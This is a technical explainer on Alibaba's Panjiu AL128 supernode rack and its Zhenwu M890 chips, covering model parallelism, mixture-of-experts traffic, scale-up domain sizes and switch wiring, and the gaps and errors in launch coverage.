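# Alibaba's Panjiu AL128: the 128-chip Zhenwu M890 server system of May 2026

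## Why large AI models need many chips wired together

China's Alibaba Cloud launched the Panjiu AL128, an AI server system, in May 2026. It is a single data-centre rack of 128 Zhenwu M890 AI chips, connected by an internal network that carries data between them much faster than ordinary data-centre networking. It is designed mainly to run large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. The industry calls such a machine a supernode, which TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* describes as a set of chips wired so tightly that software treats them as one very large chip. In practice, the software still has to divide the model among the chips, and how it does so determines how fast the wiring needs to be.

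### The chip and its memory

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. It is often called a "card" in Chinese sources and may be called a GPU, NPU or PPU in papers. The chip has fast memory next to the processor and works at full speed only on numbers stored there. The M890 has 144 gigabytes (GB) of this memory.

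A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB, which requires the memory of fourteen M890s. At one byte per parameter, they fit on seven chips, with almost no room left for other data. Models of this size are no longer unusual. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the networks that join AI chips, lists Kimi K2 at 1 trillion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. In September 2026, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

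Besides the weights, the chips' memory has to hold the KV cache (short for key-value cache), which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, using the cache to avoid recomputing everything for each new token. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations in progress. *UltraEP* (Wei, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two phases strain different parts of the chip: prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, while every step of decode has to fetch the weights and cache from memory again and does little arithmetic with them. Users notice slow prefill as a long wait before the answer begins (the time to first token)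 and slow decode as text that appears slowly.

Training a model takes even more memory than running it, because the chips hold continually updated corrections to the weights as well as the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues calculate that the weights alone need at least 13 of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips, and the training data structures at least 102. Processing the training text in 60 days would take about 18,500 H100s, and Meta has reported using more than 16,000. So one copy of a model occupies tens of chips, perhaps one or two hundred. The thousands of additional chips shorten the training time, and they do not all have to be on the fastest network.

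### Four ways to divide the work

Manufacturers usually give memory sizes and chip-to-chip speeds in bytes, but the speeds of network cards and switches in bits. A byte is eight bits, so a network card sold as 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The M890's link to other chips has a stated speed of 800 GB/s, which is eight times as fast as that card.

Engineers have four standard ways of spreading a model over chips, and they usually combine several.

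Data parallelism puts the least load on the connections between chips. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. During training, the groups must combine their corrections to the weights, which involves a lot of data but happens only once per step. Copies that serve users do not need to exchange anything.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. When one group finishes, it passes its intermediate results to the next. For 8,192 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, these results take up 268 megabytes (MB) at each boundary between groups. There may be only one boundary. For example, Meta ran the model for users on two eight-chip servers, with the boundary between the servers, where the network is slower than inside each server.

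Tensor parallelism splits the work within each layer. Each chip does part of the same multiplication, and the chips must add up their partial results before any of them can continue. With the same 8,192 tokens and eight chips in a ring, each chip has to send about 470 MB, which requires 235 GB/s of outgoing bandwidth to finish in two milliseconds. This happens repeatedly in every layer. During decode, the chips exchange far less data (one token is 33 kilobytes), but delay becomes the problem. Xu and colleagues assume two exchanges in each of Llama's 126 layers, a target of 10 to 25 milliseconds per token, and a tenth of that time for communication. Each exchange then has 4 to 10 microseconds to finish, whatever the bandwidth.

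Expert parallelism, the fourth way, works only with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, but most large open models now use this design. Expert parallelism is also the main reason for building machines like the AL128.

### What happens in one mixture-of-experts layer

In an ordinary model, every token passes through all the weights. An MoE layer contains many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and selects the highest-scoring few. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 of these experts in a layer and uses eight per token. The amount of computation for a token depends on those eight, but memory has to hold all 256 because the next token may need any of them.

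Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with a toy layer of four experts on two chips, where each token goes to two experts. If a token starts on the first chip and the router selects one expert there and one on the second chip, a copy of the token has to cross the network and the result has to come back. In full, the steps are these:

1. Each chip runs the router on its own tokens.
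2. The chips exchange counts, so that each one has the sizes of the deliveries to come.
3. In the "dispatch" step, every chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the selected experts.
4. Each chip sorts the arrivals by expert and does the multiplications.
5. In the "combine" step, the results travel back, and the original chip adds them up using the router's scores.

Xu and colleagues put numbers on this for DeepSeek-V3. Suppose each chip starts the layer with 512 tokens. A token at this point is a row of 7,168 numbers of two bytes each. In the worst case, all eight of its experts are on other chips, and the dispatch step comes to

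512 × 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 58.7 MB

per chip. The combine step returns about the same, which makes 117.4 MB. If the layer can afford to wait between half a millisecond and one millisecond for all this, each chip needs 117 to 235 GB/s. A network card of 800 Gb/s, at 100 GB/s, falls short even of the lower figure, and several chips may have to share the card. At 800 GB/s the same traffic takes about 0.15 milliseconds, or 0.3 if the stated speed adds both directions together, as figures for chip links often do. The difference sounds tiny, but it recurs in every MoE layer, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 94 of them.

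Real traffic can be lighter than this worst case because some of the selected experts will be local. It can also be more uneven because some experts are selected more often than others.

Operators spread the experts across many chips, despite the added traffic, partly for memory and partly because a chip multiplies efficiently only when it can apply the same weights to many tokens together. An MoE layer scatters the tokens. If each token in a batch of K goes to k of E experts, each expert receives K × k/E tokens on average. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the efficient number at about 128 tokens per expert. For DeepSeek-V3, where k/E is 8/256, that requires a batch of 4,096. In ordinary decode each conversation contributes one token per step, so the operator needs about 4,096 conversations in progress at once. With eight chips, each would have to hold the KV caches of 512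 conversations and 32 experts from each layer. With 64 chips, each holds the caches of 64 conversations and four experts from each layer.

The same paper concludes that an operator of a large MoE model must either spread it over 96 to 320 chips or use less than 10% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. That is probably too strict as a rule, since Wei and colleagues describe groups of 32 or 64 chips as normal in production. But the paper is right that a large MoE model needs many chips to use them efficiently, and eight is far fewer than either source describes.

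In a large group, each chip holds only a few experts, so a popular expert overloads its chip and all the others have to wait. In Wei and colleagues' tests, on up to 256 chips, the busiest chip had between 1.3 and 4 times the average load. Their solution, UltraEP, copies popular experts to less busy chips during the computation, rebalancing the load at every layer. This cut the busiest chip's load to between 1.01 and 1.04 times the average and raised throughput 1.49-fold compared with no balancing. UltraEP needs a fast network across the whole group, because moving expert weights between ordinary servers in the time available would be impractical.

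### Scale-up, scale-out and the move to whole racks

A scale-up domain is the set of chips that can reach one another over the fastest network. A slower network, the scale-out network, joins many domains into a cluster. Wei and colleagues put typical bandwidth at hundreds of GB/s per chip within a domain and tens of GB/s per network card on the scale-out network. Chips within a domain can also read and write one another's memory more or less directly. On the scale-out network, data travels in packets through a network card and often through several layers of switches, where it may meet congestion.

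Alibaba Cloud also describes a third layer in its technical account of the AL128, the general data-centre network, which carries storage and user traffic. Its design gives each chip 400 to 800 Gb/s (50 to 100 GB/s) on the scale-out network. Tensor and expert parallelism therefore belong inside the scale-up domain wherever they fit, while pipeline and data parallelism can more easily run outside it.

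A domain is a group of chips wired to share a fast network, while a rack is the cabinet that houses chips. One rack can hold a single domain or two separate ones, and a domain can also run across several racks. A buyer therefore cannot tell how many chips share the fast network just from knowing that a rack contains 128 of them.

For years the fast network connected only the four or eight chips inside a server. Tensor parallelism fits into eight chips reasonably well, but expert parallelism over 32 or 64 chips needs more than one server, so designers extended the fast links across a whole rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips this way. Alibaba's previous chip, the Zhenwu 810E, worked in domains of 16, and the M890 raises that to 64, as TechRadar reports.

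A large MoE model does not strictly need a rack-sized domain. DeepSeek trained V3 with its experts spread over 64 chips in eight separate servers, using the cluster network between them. But on eight-chip servers, the chips will spend more time waiting unless the software gives them other work in the meantime. A bigger domain gives the buyer more speed and better use of expensive chips, though how much depends on the model and the number of users.

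Alibaba Cloud estimates that a single inference task (running a model, as opposed to training it) can work on a domain of 8 to 32 chips, that 32 to 128 chips are preferable for long conversations and wide expert parallelism, and that 64 to 128 will cover most such uses for the next three years. The company sells a 128-chip rack, and it offers no measurements by domain size to support these estimates. Xu and colleagues don't recommend a specific number. They argue that the right size depends on the model, the chip and how the work is divided, and their inference examples include 16 chips for Llama 3.1 405B and 32 for the prefill phase of DeepSeek-V3.

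### Alibaba Cloud, T-Head and the Chinese market

Alibaba is best known for online shopping, but its AI cloud and computing services had revenue of 60.97 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, up 53% from a year earlier and more than a fifth of the group's total, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Alibaba Cloud designs the AL128 rack and rents out computing time. T-Head, a subsidiary founded in 2018, makes the chips and the switch chip that connects them. Alibaba had delivered 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all types to more than 400 customers by the May launch, NDTV reported. T-Head may not remain a purely internal supplier for long, as it filed confidentially for a Hong Kong stock listing in September 2026, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI chip unit T-Head files for Hong Kong IPO*. Alibaba also develops the Qwen language models, so it uses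 its own hardware heavily.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It allows approved Chinese customers to buy the Nvidia H200, but Beijing is reluctant to depend on American technology and has withheld approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Chinese companies are buying domestic chips instead. In a June 2026 survey cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026), they expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the following year, up from 30%.

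## Reading Alibaba's May 2026 announcement

Alibaba launched the M890 version of the rack at the Alibaba Cloud Summit in Hangzhou on 20 May 2026. On the same day it launched the M890 chip, along with a switch chip, a language model called Qwen3.7-Max and a set of cloud services for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through multi-step tasks and calls other programs along the way. The company described the launch in a summary on the group's website, Alibaba (2026), and in a longer press release, Alibaba (2025), whose dateline misprints the year.

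The summary also says that Alibaba had its new model, Qwen3.7-Max, write a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) for the M890, a chip the model had not encountered in training. After 35 hours and more than 1,000 calls to other programs, the model had produced a kernel ten times as fast as T-Head's official one. Alibaba presents this as a success for Qwen, but prospective users of the rack could also read it as a sign that T-Head's own software left much of the chip's speed unused, at least for that operation.

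### The parts and their jobs

| Part | Job in the system | Figures at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Panjiu AL128 | The rack, with its power supply, cooling and internal wiring | 128 AI chips |
| Zhenwu M890 | Does the model's arithmetic and holds its weights and KV cache | 144 GB of memory, 800 GB/s to other chips, number formats from FP32 to FP4 |
| ICN Switch 1.0 | Passes data between M890s on the fast network | 25.6 terabits per second in total, full bandwidth among 64 chips |
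| Yitian processor | Host: runs the operating system, prepares data and hands work to the AI chips | None for this rack |
| Panmai network cards | Connect the AI chips to other racks over the scale-out network | None for this rack |

The number formats determine how much memory a model takes up. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, and FP4 uses four bits, or half a byte. A trillion parameters in FP4 need 500 GB, which fits on four M890s, compared with fourteen at two bytes per parameter. Fewer bits also mean less precision. ServerNews' *Alibaba представила ИИ-ускоритель Zhenwu M890, который втрое быстрее предшественника* (2026) accordingly lists the 32-bit and 16-bit formats for training and the 8-bit and 4-bit ones for running finished models.

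The previous chip, the Zhenwu 810E, had 96 GB of memory and 700 GB/s of chip-to-chip bandwidth, according to Chen's *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. The M890 therefore has half again as much memory but only a seventh more bandwidth. If it is three times as fast as the 810E, as Alibaba claims, bandwidth has grown much less than computing speed, and the chips may spend a larger share of their time waiting for data.

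The evidence for the last two rows of the table is weaker, because neither company text mentions Yitian or Panmai. *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA's Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* (Mujtaba, 2026) places both in the rack, which is plausible, since T-Head makes both product lines for data centres. But the rack also accepts other makers' processors, so a buyer would need to ask which host processor is inside. Even a Yitian host would be outside the fast network. In September, IT之家's *阿里平头哥首次公布 CPU 规划* (2026) reported T-Head's statement that a future model, the Yitian 750, will be able to connect directly to Zhenwu chips over ICN.

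Having several hosts also makes the rack less like a single machine. According to Alibaba Cloud's technical account, one operating system controls 8, 16 or 32 AI chips. A rack of 128 would therefore run between four and sixteen operating systems, and the software that serves the model has to coordinate them.

### A rack design older than its chip

Alibaba Cloud first showed the AL128 eight months before the Hangzhou launch, at its Apsara Conference in September 2025. It was then a frame for several makers' chips. A notice from that week, GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud releases the new generation of Pangu 128 Super Node AI* (2025), describes a cabinet that holds 128 AI chips and supports more than one type. (The notice gets the name wrong: Pangu is Huawei's family of AI models.)

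According to Alibaba Cloud's technical account, host processors, AI chips, switches and power supplies sit in separate modules, so an operator can change one kind without redesigning the rest. The rack supports several protocols for the fast links, including Nvidia's NVLink and the open standard UALink. It has room for up to 144 AI chips, 16 more than the 128 in the system's name.

In May 2026, Alibaba added a version built on its own silicon, with the M890 as the AI chip and ICN Switch 1.0 connecting the chips. *百納秒超低時延！阿里雲峰會重磅發布平頭哥真武M890晶片 性能是前一代的3倍* (陳, 2026) describes the May server as a continuation of the AL128 design.

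Some of the launch figures are older than the chip. The 2025 notice already included a delay on the order of a hundred nanoseconds and a total bandwidth on the "peta" scale. Those were targets or properties of the general design, so their reappearance in May doesn't show that anyone had measured them on a rack of M890s. The notice's claim of 50% better inference performance compares the AL128 with older server designs at equal computing power, so it cannot be a result for the M890 either.

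陳 also reports that 128 chips in one cabinet set an industry record for density. The 2025 rack held the same number, and it is double-wide, so it holds about 64 chips per ordinary rack width.

### Four names that coverage mixes up

The Panjiu AL128 is a rack design that does not have to contain any Zhenwu M890 chips, and Alibaba Cloud can also install the M890 in other arrangements.

Alibaba Cloud began renting out the Lingjun M890 instance in August 2026. It connects 64 chips with a total of 9,216 GB of memory, half as much as an AL128. Lingjun is also the name of the company's wider AI computing platform. *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型* (钟, 2026), a report on the August launch, lists the instance's chip as the "M890P" but does not explain the P. The chip's memory and link speed match those of the M890, and the P may mark a variant or simply be part of the product name.

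"M890 supernode" is the least reliable label. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026) uses "supernode" for 128 M890s, while TechRadar uses it for the rented group of 64. A performance figure for "the M890 supernode" is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher gives the number of chips.

### Why Alibaba says agents need such a machine

Alibaba presented the rack as a machine for agents. A chatbot user sends a question and reads the answer, whereas an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions in one task and may work alongside other agents. Alibaba says this produces sudden, unpredictable bursts of requests that overwhelm ordinary clusters. In its press release, the company also says agents need a lot of memory to retain context, fast links to coordinate with one another, and low-precision arithmetic to keep answers quick and cheap.

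Many simultaneous requests suit a large group of chips, because an MoE model needs thousands of conversations in progress to use its chips efficiently, and busy agents can supply them. To absorb a burst of requests, however, an operator needs spare chips and software that sends requests to them. Separate copies of a model can share the extra work without a fast link between the copies. A group of 64 chips evens out irregular arrivals better than eight separate groups of eight, but all 64 are short of work once the burst is over.

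At the summit, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Li Feifei, also described agents' workloads as irregular, short-lived and sudden, according to udn's *布局AI代理需求 阿里巴巴推新一代真武晶片超節點伺服器* (2026). But Li was explaining why the company had given its cloud products interfaces that agents can operate, which is a software change that would make sense on any hardware.

Long contexts make a better case, because every group of chips that works independently needs its own copy of the weights. Take 128 M890s, with 18,432 GB in total, and a model of a trillion parameters at one byte each. Leaving aside other working data, this much memory remains for KV caches:

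| Chips in each group | Copies of the model | Memory left for caches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 2,432 GB |
| 16 | 8 | 10,432 GB |
| 32 | 4 | 14,432 GB |
| 64 | 2 | 16,432 GB |
| 128 | 1 | 17,432 GB |

Going from 8 chips to 32 gives the caches about six times as much room, but going from 64 to 128 adds only 6%. With bigger models, more of the benefit comes from bigger groups. A model with five trillion parameters does not fit on 32 chips at this precision, and going from 64 to 128 gives its caches 59% more room.

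The weakest part of the case is the claim about coordination between agents, which Mo and Kim repeated in their Reuters report on the launch. Agents mostly coordinate by sending one another text. Even 100,000 tokens come to roughly half a megabyte, which a 400 Gb/s network card can carry in about ten microseconds. The M890's 800 GB/s links are meant to connect the parts of a single model split across many chips. They would help agents coordinate only in special cases, such as copying a KV cache to another chip so that a second agent need not reprocess the same text.

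Alibaba's launch texts contain no measurements of agent traffic and no test of the same chips in smaller groups. Alibaba Cloud's estimate that a single inference task can run on 8 to 32 chips also applies to requests from agents. Agents are a good reason to want many chips with plenty of memory, but whether 128 chips should work as one group depends mainly on model size.

### What Alibaba left out

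The May texts lack most of the figures a buyer would need to compare the AL128 with another machine, and later reports supply few of them.

- Peak arithmetic speed: Alibaba gave only a multiple of the 810E's performance. In September it introduced the M890's successor, the V900, as three times as fast as the M890, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that this claim had no absolute figure behind it either. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* (2026) was still giving the same multiple in late November.
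- Memory type and memory speed: T-Head did name the 810E's memory type, HBM2e, when it published that chip's details in January, as Chen (2026), in *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip*, reported. For the M890, the launch texts give only the capacity. This is a serious omission, because decode depends heavily on memory speed.
- Power draw: Alibaba Cloud's rack design can supply up to 350 kilowatts, but that is a ceiling for whatever chips an operator installs, and 128 M890s may need much less. TechRadar found no consumption figure for the rented instance in August.
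- Price: The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China's NVIDIA alternative push hardens* listed the price per chip among the undisclosed details in May. In August the rented instance had no public price.
- Manufacturer: The Next Web reports that the chip uses a process that Chinese factories can run without US-controlled lithography equipment, but names no factory. ServerNews mentions SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, when it relays doubts from the analysts at Counterpoint Research about how many chips domestic plants can produce. Alibaba has not confirmed that SMIC makes the M890.
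- Number of racks: the nearest thing to a count is a description of the M890 supernodes as a "100,000-card" cluster, in IT168's *加快云上超节点算力规模化供给，阿里云超节点Q4将开新服* (2026). If Alibaba Cloud has installed 100,000 M890s, they would fill about 780 racks of 128. The phrase may instead describe how large the cluster can grow, since 钟 gives 130,000 chips of mixed types as the network's limit for one cluster.

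Other Chinese chipmakers publish more specifications than Alibaba does. TechRadar's *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032* contrasts the V900 with Huawei's Ascend 960DT, for which Huawei has published both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

### Grading the reports

Some articles do print figures for what Alibaba left out, so a reader has to know where each figure comes from.

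Alibaba's own texts are the best evidence for names, parts and simple specifications. Any customer can check whether a chip has 144 GB of memory, so the company has little reason to misstate it. Its claims about speed are harder to check, and Alibaba makes them as the seller.

The Reuters report by Mo and Kim attributes most of its statements to Alibaba, but it states the threefold speed gain as fact. It also gives the schedule for the next two chips, which is missing from the two company texts. The report is good evidence that Alibaba made the announcement, but Reuters did not test the chip.

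Counting reports does not help much, because many have the same origin. udn names its sources, which include Alibaba's WeChat account and three other news outlets, but it shares an odd error with etnet's *【ＡＩ】阿里雲發布平頭哥真武M890及ICN Switch互聯芯片* (2026). Both call the AL128 a "number node" (號節點) server instead of a "supernode" (超節點) server. They probably took the sentence from the same text, in which case they count as one source for it.

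Mujtaba's article lists the M890's speed as 0.6 petaflops (0.6 quadrillion operations per second) at 16-bit precision and its memory as HBM3. It also describes the chip as three times as fast as Nvidia's H20, whereas Alibaba claimed it was three times as fast as the 810E. None of these details is in Alibaba's texts, and Mujtaba gives no source for them. Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* repeats the memory type. Peddie (2026), in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*, repeats the memory type and the speed, and credits the M890 with 560,000 shipments, which is Alibaba's total for all Zhenwu chips. The speed and memory type may still be correct, but the repetition adds no evidence.

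Anonymous rewrites such as AI Tool Pulse (2026) are the least reliable sources. AI Tool Pulse says the M890 runs "extremely large foundation models entirely on-chip", but a trillion-parameter model needs four of these chips even in FP4.

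## Working out how many chips share the fast network

Reports of the May launch differ on how many chips share the fast network. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*, which draws on the Chinese news site Mydrivers, describes 128 chips that operate as a single computer. Alibaba says ICN Switch 1.0, the chip that carries the traffic, gives groups of 64 chips congestion-free communication. Some reporters gave both numbers. 陳 wrote that the switch chip connects 64 chips at full bandwidth, and then that it lets 128 M890s count logically as one computing node. Chen mentioned full-bandwidth links among 64 chips and a 128-chip server in neighbouring sentences, without explaining how the two numbers relate.

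The number of chips sharing the fast network matters when one model runs on the whole rack. If all 128 chips belong to one scale-up domain, any chip can reach any other at 800 GB/s. If the rack has two domains of 64, traffic between them may have to go through ordinary network cards at a fraction of that speed. The published rack design has two domains. The M890 version probably does too, though Alibaba has not published its wiring.

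### Inside the rack

The most detailed description is Alibaba Cloud's technical account of the 2025 design. Seen from the front, the double-wide cabinet has AI chips and switches on the left, and host processors and power supplies on the right. The left side consists of an upper and a lower section with the same contents:

- At the front are 16 chip nodes, which are removable units with four AI chips each. That makes 64 chips.
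- At the back are eight switch nodes, each with one or two switch chips.

The front and rear nodes cross at right angles, so each chip node plugs into all eight switch nodes behind it through connectors at the crossings. Each section has 16 × 8 = 128 crossings.

Alibaba Cloud gives a range of 64 to 72 chips per section, in 16 to 17 nodes. These numbers do not quite agree, because each node holds four chips, so 17 nodes hold only 68. A section of 72 chips, half of the 144-chip rack that the design allows, would need 18 nodes. The 128-chip version has two sections, each with 16 nodes and 64 chips.

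Each section is a separate scale-up domain, which Alibaba Cloud labels "AL64". It uses "AL128" for a single domain of 128 chips, and in 2025 it promised support for such a domain "later". Much of the confusion probably arises because the rack's name matches both the number of chips in the cabinet and Alibaba Cloud's label for a fast network that the cabinet did not yet have.

According to the same account, Alibaba Cloud favors the larger domain because it expects models of 10 trillion parameters to become common within two to three years. It considers about 128 chips per domain the best balance between performance and practical engineering for such models. A reader who sees only this argument could easily conclude that the rack already has a 128-chip domain.

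### Following the ports

Alibaba Cloud's worked example uses switch chips with 64 ports, where a port is the connection point for one link. Ports 0 and 8 of every AI chip lead to switch node 0, and ports 1 and 9 lead to switch node 1. The pattern continues up to ports 7 and 15, which lead to switch node 7, so each AI chip has 16 ports, two for each switch node.

With two switch chips in every node, those 16 ports lead to 16 different switch chips. Alibaba Cloud does not say that port 0 goes to one switch chip in the node and port 8 to the other, but the port count strongly suggests it, because a 64-port switch chip that took two ports from each AI chip could connect only 32 AI chips. *超节点系列报告三* (陈 and 李, 2026), a research report from the broker Soochow Securities, also puts two 64-port switch chips in each node.

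The 64 AI chips then have 64 × 16 = 1,024 ports, and the 16 switch chips also have 16 × 64 = 1,024, so every port is in use.

Suppose that chip 5 in the upper section has a large block of data for chip 40 in the same section:

1. Chip 5 divides the data among its 16 ports.
2. Each part arrives at a different switch chip.
3. Each switch chip forwards its part through the port that leads to chip 40.
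4. Chip 40 receives the parts on its own 16 ports.

Every part passes through only one switch chip, which is called single-stage switching. The network is also non-blocking, so all 64 chips can send at full speed at once, as long as they do not all send to the same receiver. But a chip in the lower section has no port on any of these 16 switch chips, so none of them can deliver data to it.

### Why a 128-chip domain needs 128 ports

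With single-stage switching, bringing the lower section into the same domain would require every switch chip to have 128 ports, one for each AI chip. Alibaba Cloud also states this 128-port requirement.

The rule also applies outside Alibaba. *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026) states that each UALink switch must have at least as many ports as there are AI chips. In the paper's example, 32 chips connect through 32 switches with 32 links each. 陈 and 李 apply the rule to UPN512, a separate Alibaba Cloud design for 512 chips, which relies on 512-port switch chips.

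The rule holds only if every pair of chips must communicate at full speed. Otherwise, an engineer could in theory connect all 128 AI chips so that data between any two passes through just one 64-port switch chip. Each switch chip would serve two of four groups of 32 AI chips. But chips from different groups would share only five or six of their 16 switch chips, which would cut the speed between them from 800 GB/s to between 250 and 300 GB/s. Nobody has described an AL128 wired like this, and the design would not suit a rack in which each switch node sits directly behind its own section.

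Another possibility is that the ports are split. A switch chip with 25.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) of capacity could have 64 ports of 400 Gb/s or 128 ports of 200 Gb/s. Xu and colleagues point out that splitting adds ports but no capacity. The rack has room for enough capacity, since 32 switch chips with 128 slower ports each could connect all 128 M890s at full speed, but each M890 would then need 32 ports instead of 16. Alibaba hasn't published how many ports ICN Switch 1.0 has or whether they can be split. It does say that the switch can connect up to 64 chips, which most naturally suggests 64 ports.

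A second level of switches, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix384, would also avoid the limit, but Alibaba Cloud rejects that option because it adds delay.

### Counting the switch chips

Alibaba has not published the number of switch chips in the M890 rack, so the count here is an inference from its other figures. A link speed of 800 GB/s is 6.4 Tb/s. For one section of 64 chips, the switches have to carry

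64 × 6.4 Tb/s = 409.6 Tb/s

and at 25.6 Tb/s per switch chip that takes

409.6 ÷ 25.6 = 16 switch chips.

Dividing 16 switch chips among eight switch nodes gives two per node, as in the 2025 example. The ports also match, since a 25.6 Tb/s switch chip with 64 ports has 400 Gb/s per port, and 16 such ports give an M890 its 6.4 Tb/s. The M890 and ICN Switch 1.0 therefore fit the published layout of two 64-chip domains, with no switch ports left over.

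This calculation assumes that both speeds count traffic in one direction. If the M890's figure adds the two directions together, the chip sends at 400 GB/s and receives at 400 GB/s. Makers of network switches usually count one direction, but not always. Alibaba does not specify its convention for either chip, which leaves four combinations:

| 800 GB/s per AI chip covers | 25.6 Tb/s per switch chip covers | Switch chips for 64 AI chips | Switch chips per node |
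|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | One direction | 16 | 2 |
| Both directions | One direction | 8 | 1 |
| Both directions | Both directions | 16 | 2 |
| One direction | Both directions | 32 | 4 |

The last combination is unlikely because Alibaba Cloud's design has one or two switch chips per node. The other three fit. A full rack therefore has 32 or 16 switch chips, depending on the convention. The convention matters more to a user than the number of switch chips because it determines whether an M890 can send 800 GB/s or 400 GB/s.

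The M890 uses less than half of the bandwidth the rack can carry per chip. The 2025 design reserves up to 128 high-speed transmitter-receiver circuits for each AI chip. At 112 or 224 Gb/s each, these give up to about 14 or 28 Tb/s per chip. The M890 uses 6.4 Tb/s, so the same cabinet could take much faster chips later.

### A petabit, not a petabyte

Alibaba's launch summary gives the AL128 an internal bandwidth of a "petabyte-per second". A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. The published chip speed gives a much smaller total:

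128 × 800 GB/s = 102.4 TB/s

This is about a tenth of a petabyte per second, or 819.2 Tb/s (roughly 0.8 petabits per second). To reach a petabyte per second, each chip would need links of about 7.8 TB/s, nearly ten times the M890's stated speed. Even at the rack's design maximum of 28 Tb/s per chip, 128 chips would reach only 3.6 petabits, or 0.45 petabytes, per second.

The likely cause is a confusion of bits and bytes. The September 2025 notice from GMT8 Press gives the scale-up bandwidth as "Pb/s-level", and the lowercase b usually stands for bits. Somebody probably expanded "Pb" as "petabyte" between the two announcements. If the M890's speed covers one direction, the total of 0.8 petabits per second is close enough to one to call "petabit-level". If it covers both, the chips can send about 0.4 petabits per second in total.

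The unit error is the simpler explanation, because the 2025 notice uses the phrase specifically for scale-up bandwidth. The phrase could in principle also include the speed at which chips read their own memory.

Neither version of the figure helps to decide whether 64 or 128 chips share the fast network. Both are totals of the speeds of all the chips, and the total is the same for one domain of 128 chips as for two separate domains of 64.

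### What a chip loses outside its domain

In the 2025 design, a chip can reach another domain over the scale-out network, which provides 50 to 100 GB/s per chip. That is between a sixteenth and an eighth of the 800 GB/s inside the domain. If the 800 GB/s counts both directions, the comparable figure is 400 GB/s, and the scale-out network provides between an eighth and a quarter of it.

A gap of this size is normal. 陈 and 李 put the ratio for Nvidia's chips at nine to one. Alibaba's cluster network can also support the faster end of the range. According to Alibaba's summary of its September conference (Alibaba, 2025), the HPN 8.0 network has a capacity of up to 800 Gb/s, twice that of the previous generation. But Alibaba has not published the network speed per chip for the M890 rack.

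In the account of the 2025 design, Alibaba Cloud puts the total bandwidth between supernodes at 25.6 to 51.2 Tb/s. That matches 64 chips at 400 to 800 Gb/s each; 128 chips would need 51.2 to 102.4 Tb/s. Either Alibaba Cloud was counting a single 64-chip domain as the supernode, or each chip in a full rack gets only half the stated network speed. The first explanation is more likely because every four-chip node has four network cards, so a full rack would have 128, one for each chip.

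Alibaba Cloud also claims at least 10 Tb/s of chip-to-chip bandwidth, both within and between supernodes, through a combination of scale-up and scale-out techniques. A single M890 could not reach this, because its fast link carries at most 6.4 Tb/s and a network card carries less than 1 Tb/s. The claim may refer to faster chips or to the combined bandwidth of many chips.

The practical cost depends on how the software sends the data. In Xu and colleagues' DeepSeek-V3 example, each chip exchanges 117.4 MB in one mixture-of-experts layer. Suppose an operator spreads the experts evenly over both halves of the rack and the halves have only the scale-out network between them. About half of the traffic then has to cross. The times below are estimates from bandwidth alone, and they take 800 GB/s as the speed in one direction:

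| Arrangement | Data on the limiting network, per chip | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| All experts within one fast domain | 117.4 MB | 0.15 ms |
| Experts in both halves, every copy of a token sent separately | 58.7 MB | 0.6 to 1.2 ms |
| Experts in both halves, each token sent across once | 14.7 MB | 0.15 to 0.3 ms |

In the second row, the exchange takes four to eight times as long as it would within one domain. The third row shows how much of that extra time good software could save. On average, four of a token's eight experts are in the other half. A chip can send one copy across instead of four, and a chip on the other side can forward it over the fast network. The other half then adds up its experts' results before returning them, so only one row of numbers comes back for each token. The forwarding also takes time, so the real exchange would be somewhat slower than the table shows.

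During decode, delay matters more than bandwidth. 钟 puts the delay between two chips in the rented M890 unit at less than 150 nanoseconds, while a trip through network cards and cluster switches typically takes a few microseconds. Software cannot remove that difference by sending less data, but an operator can avoid most crossings between the halves by running a separate copy of the model in each.

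### The M890 version and the link between its halves

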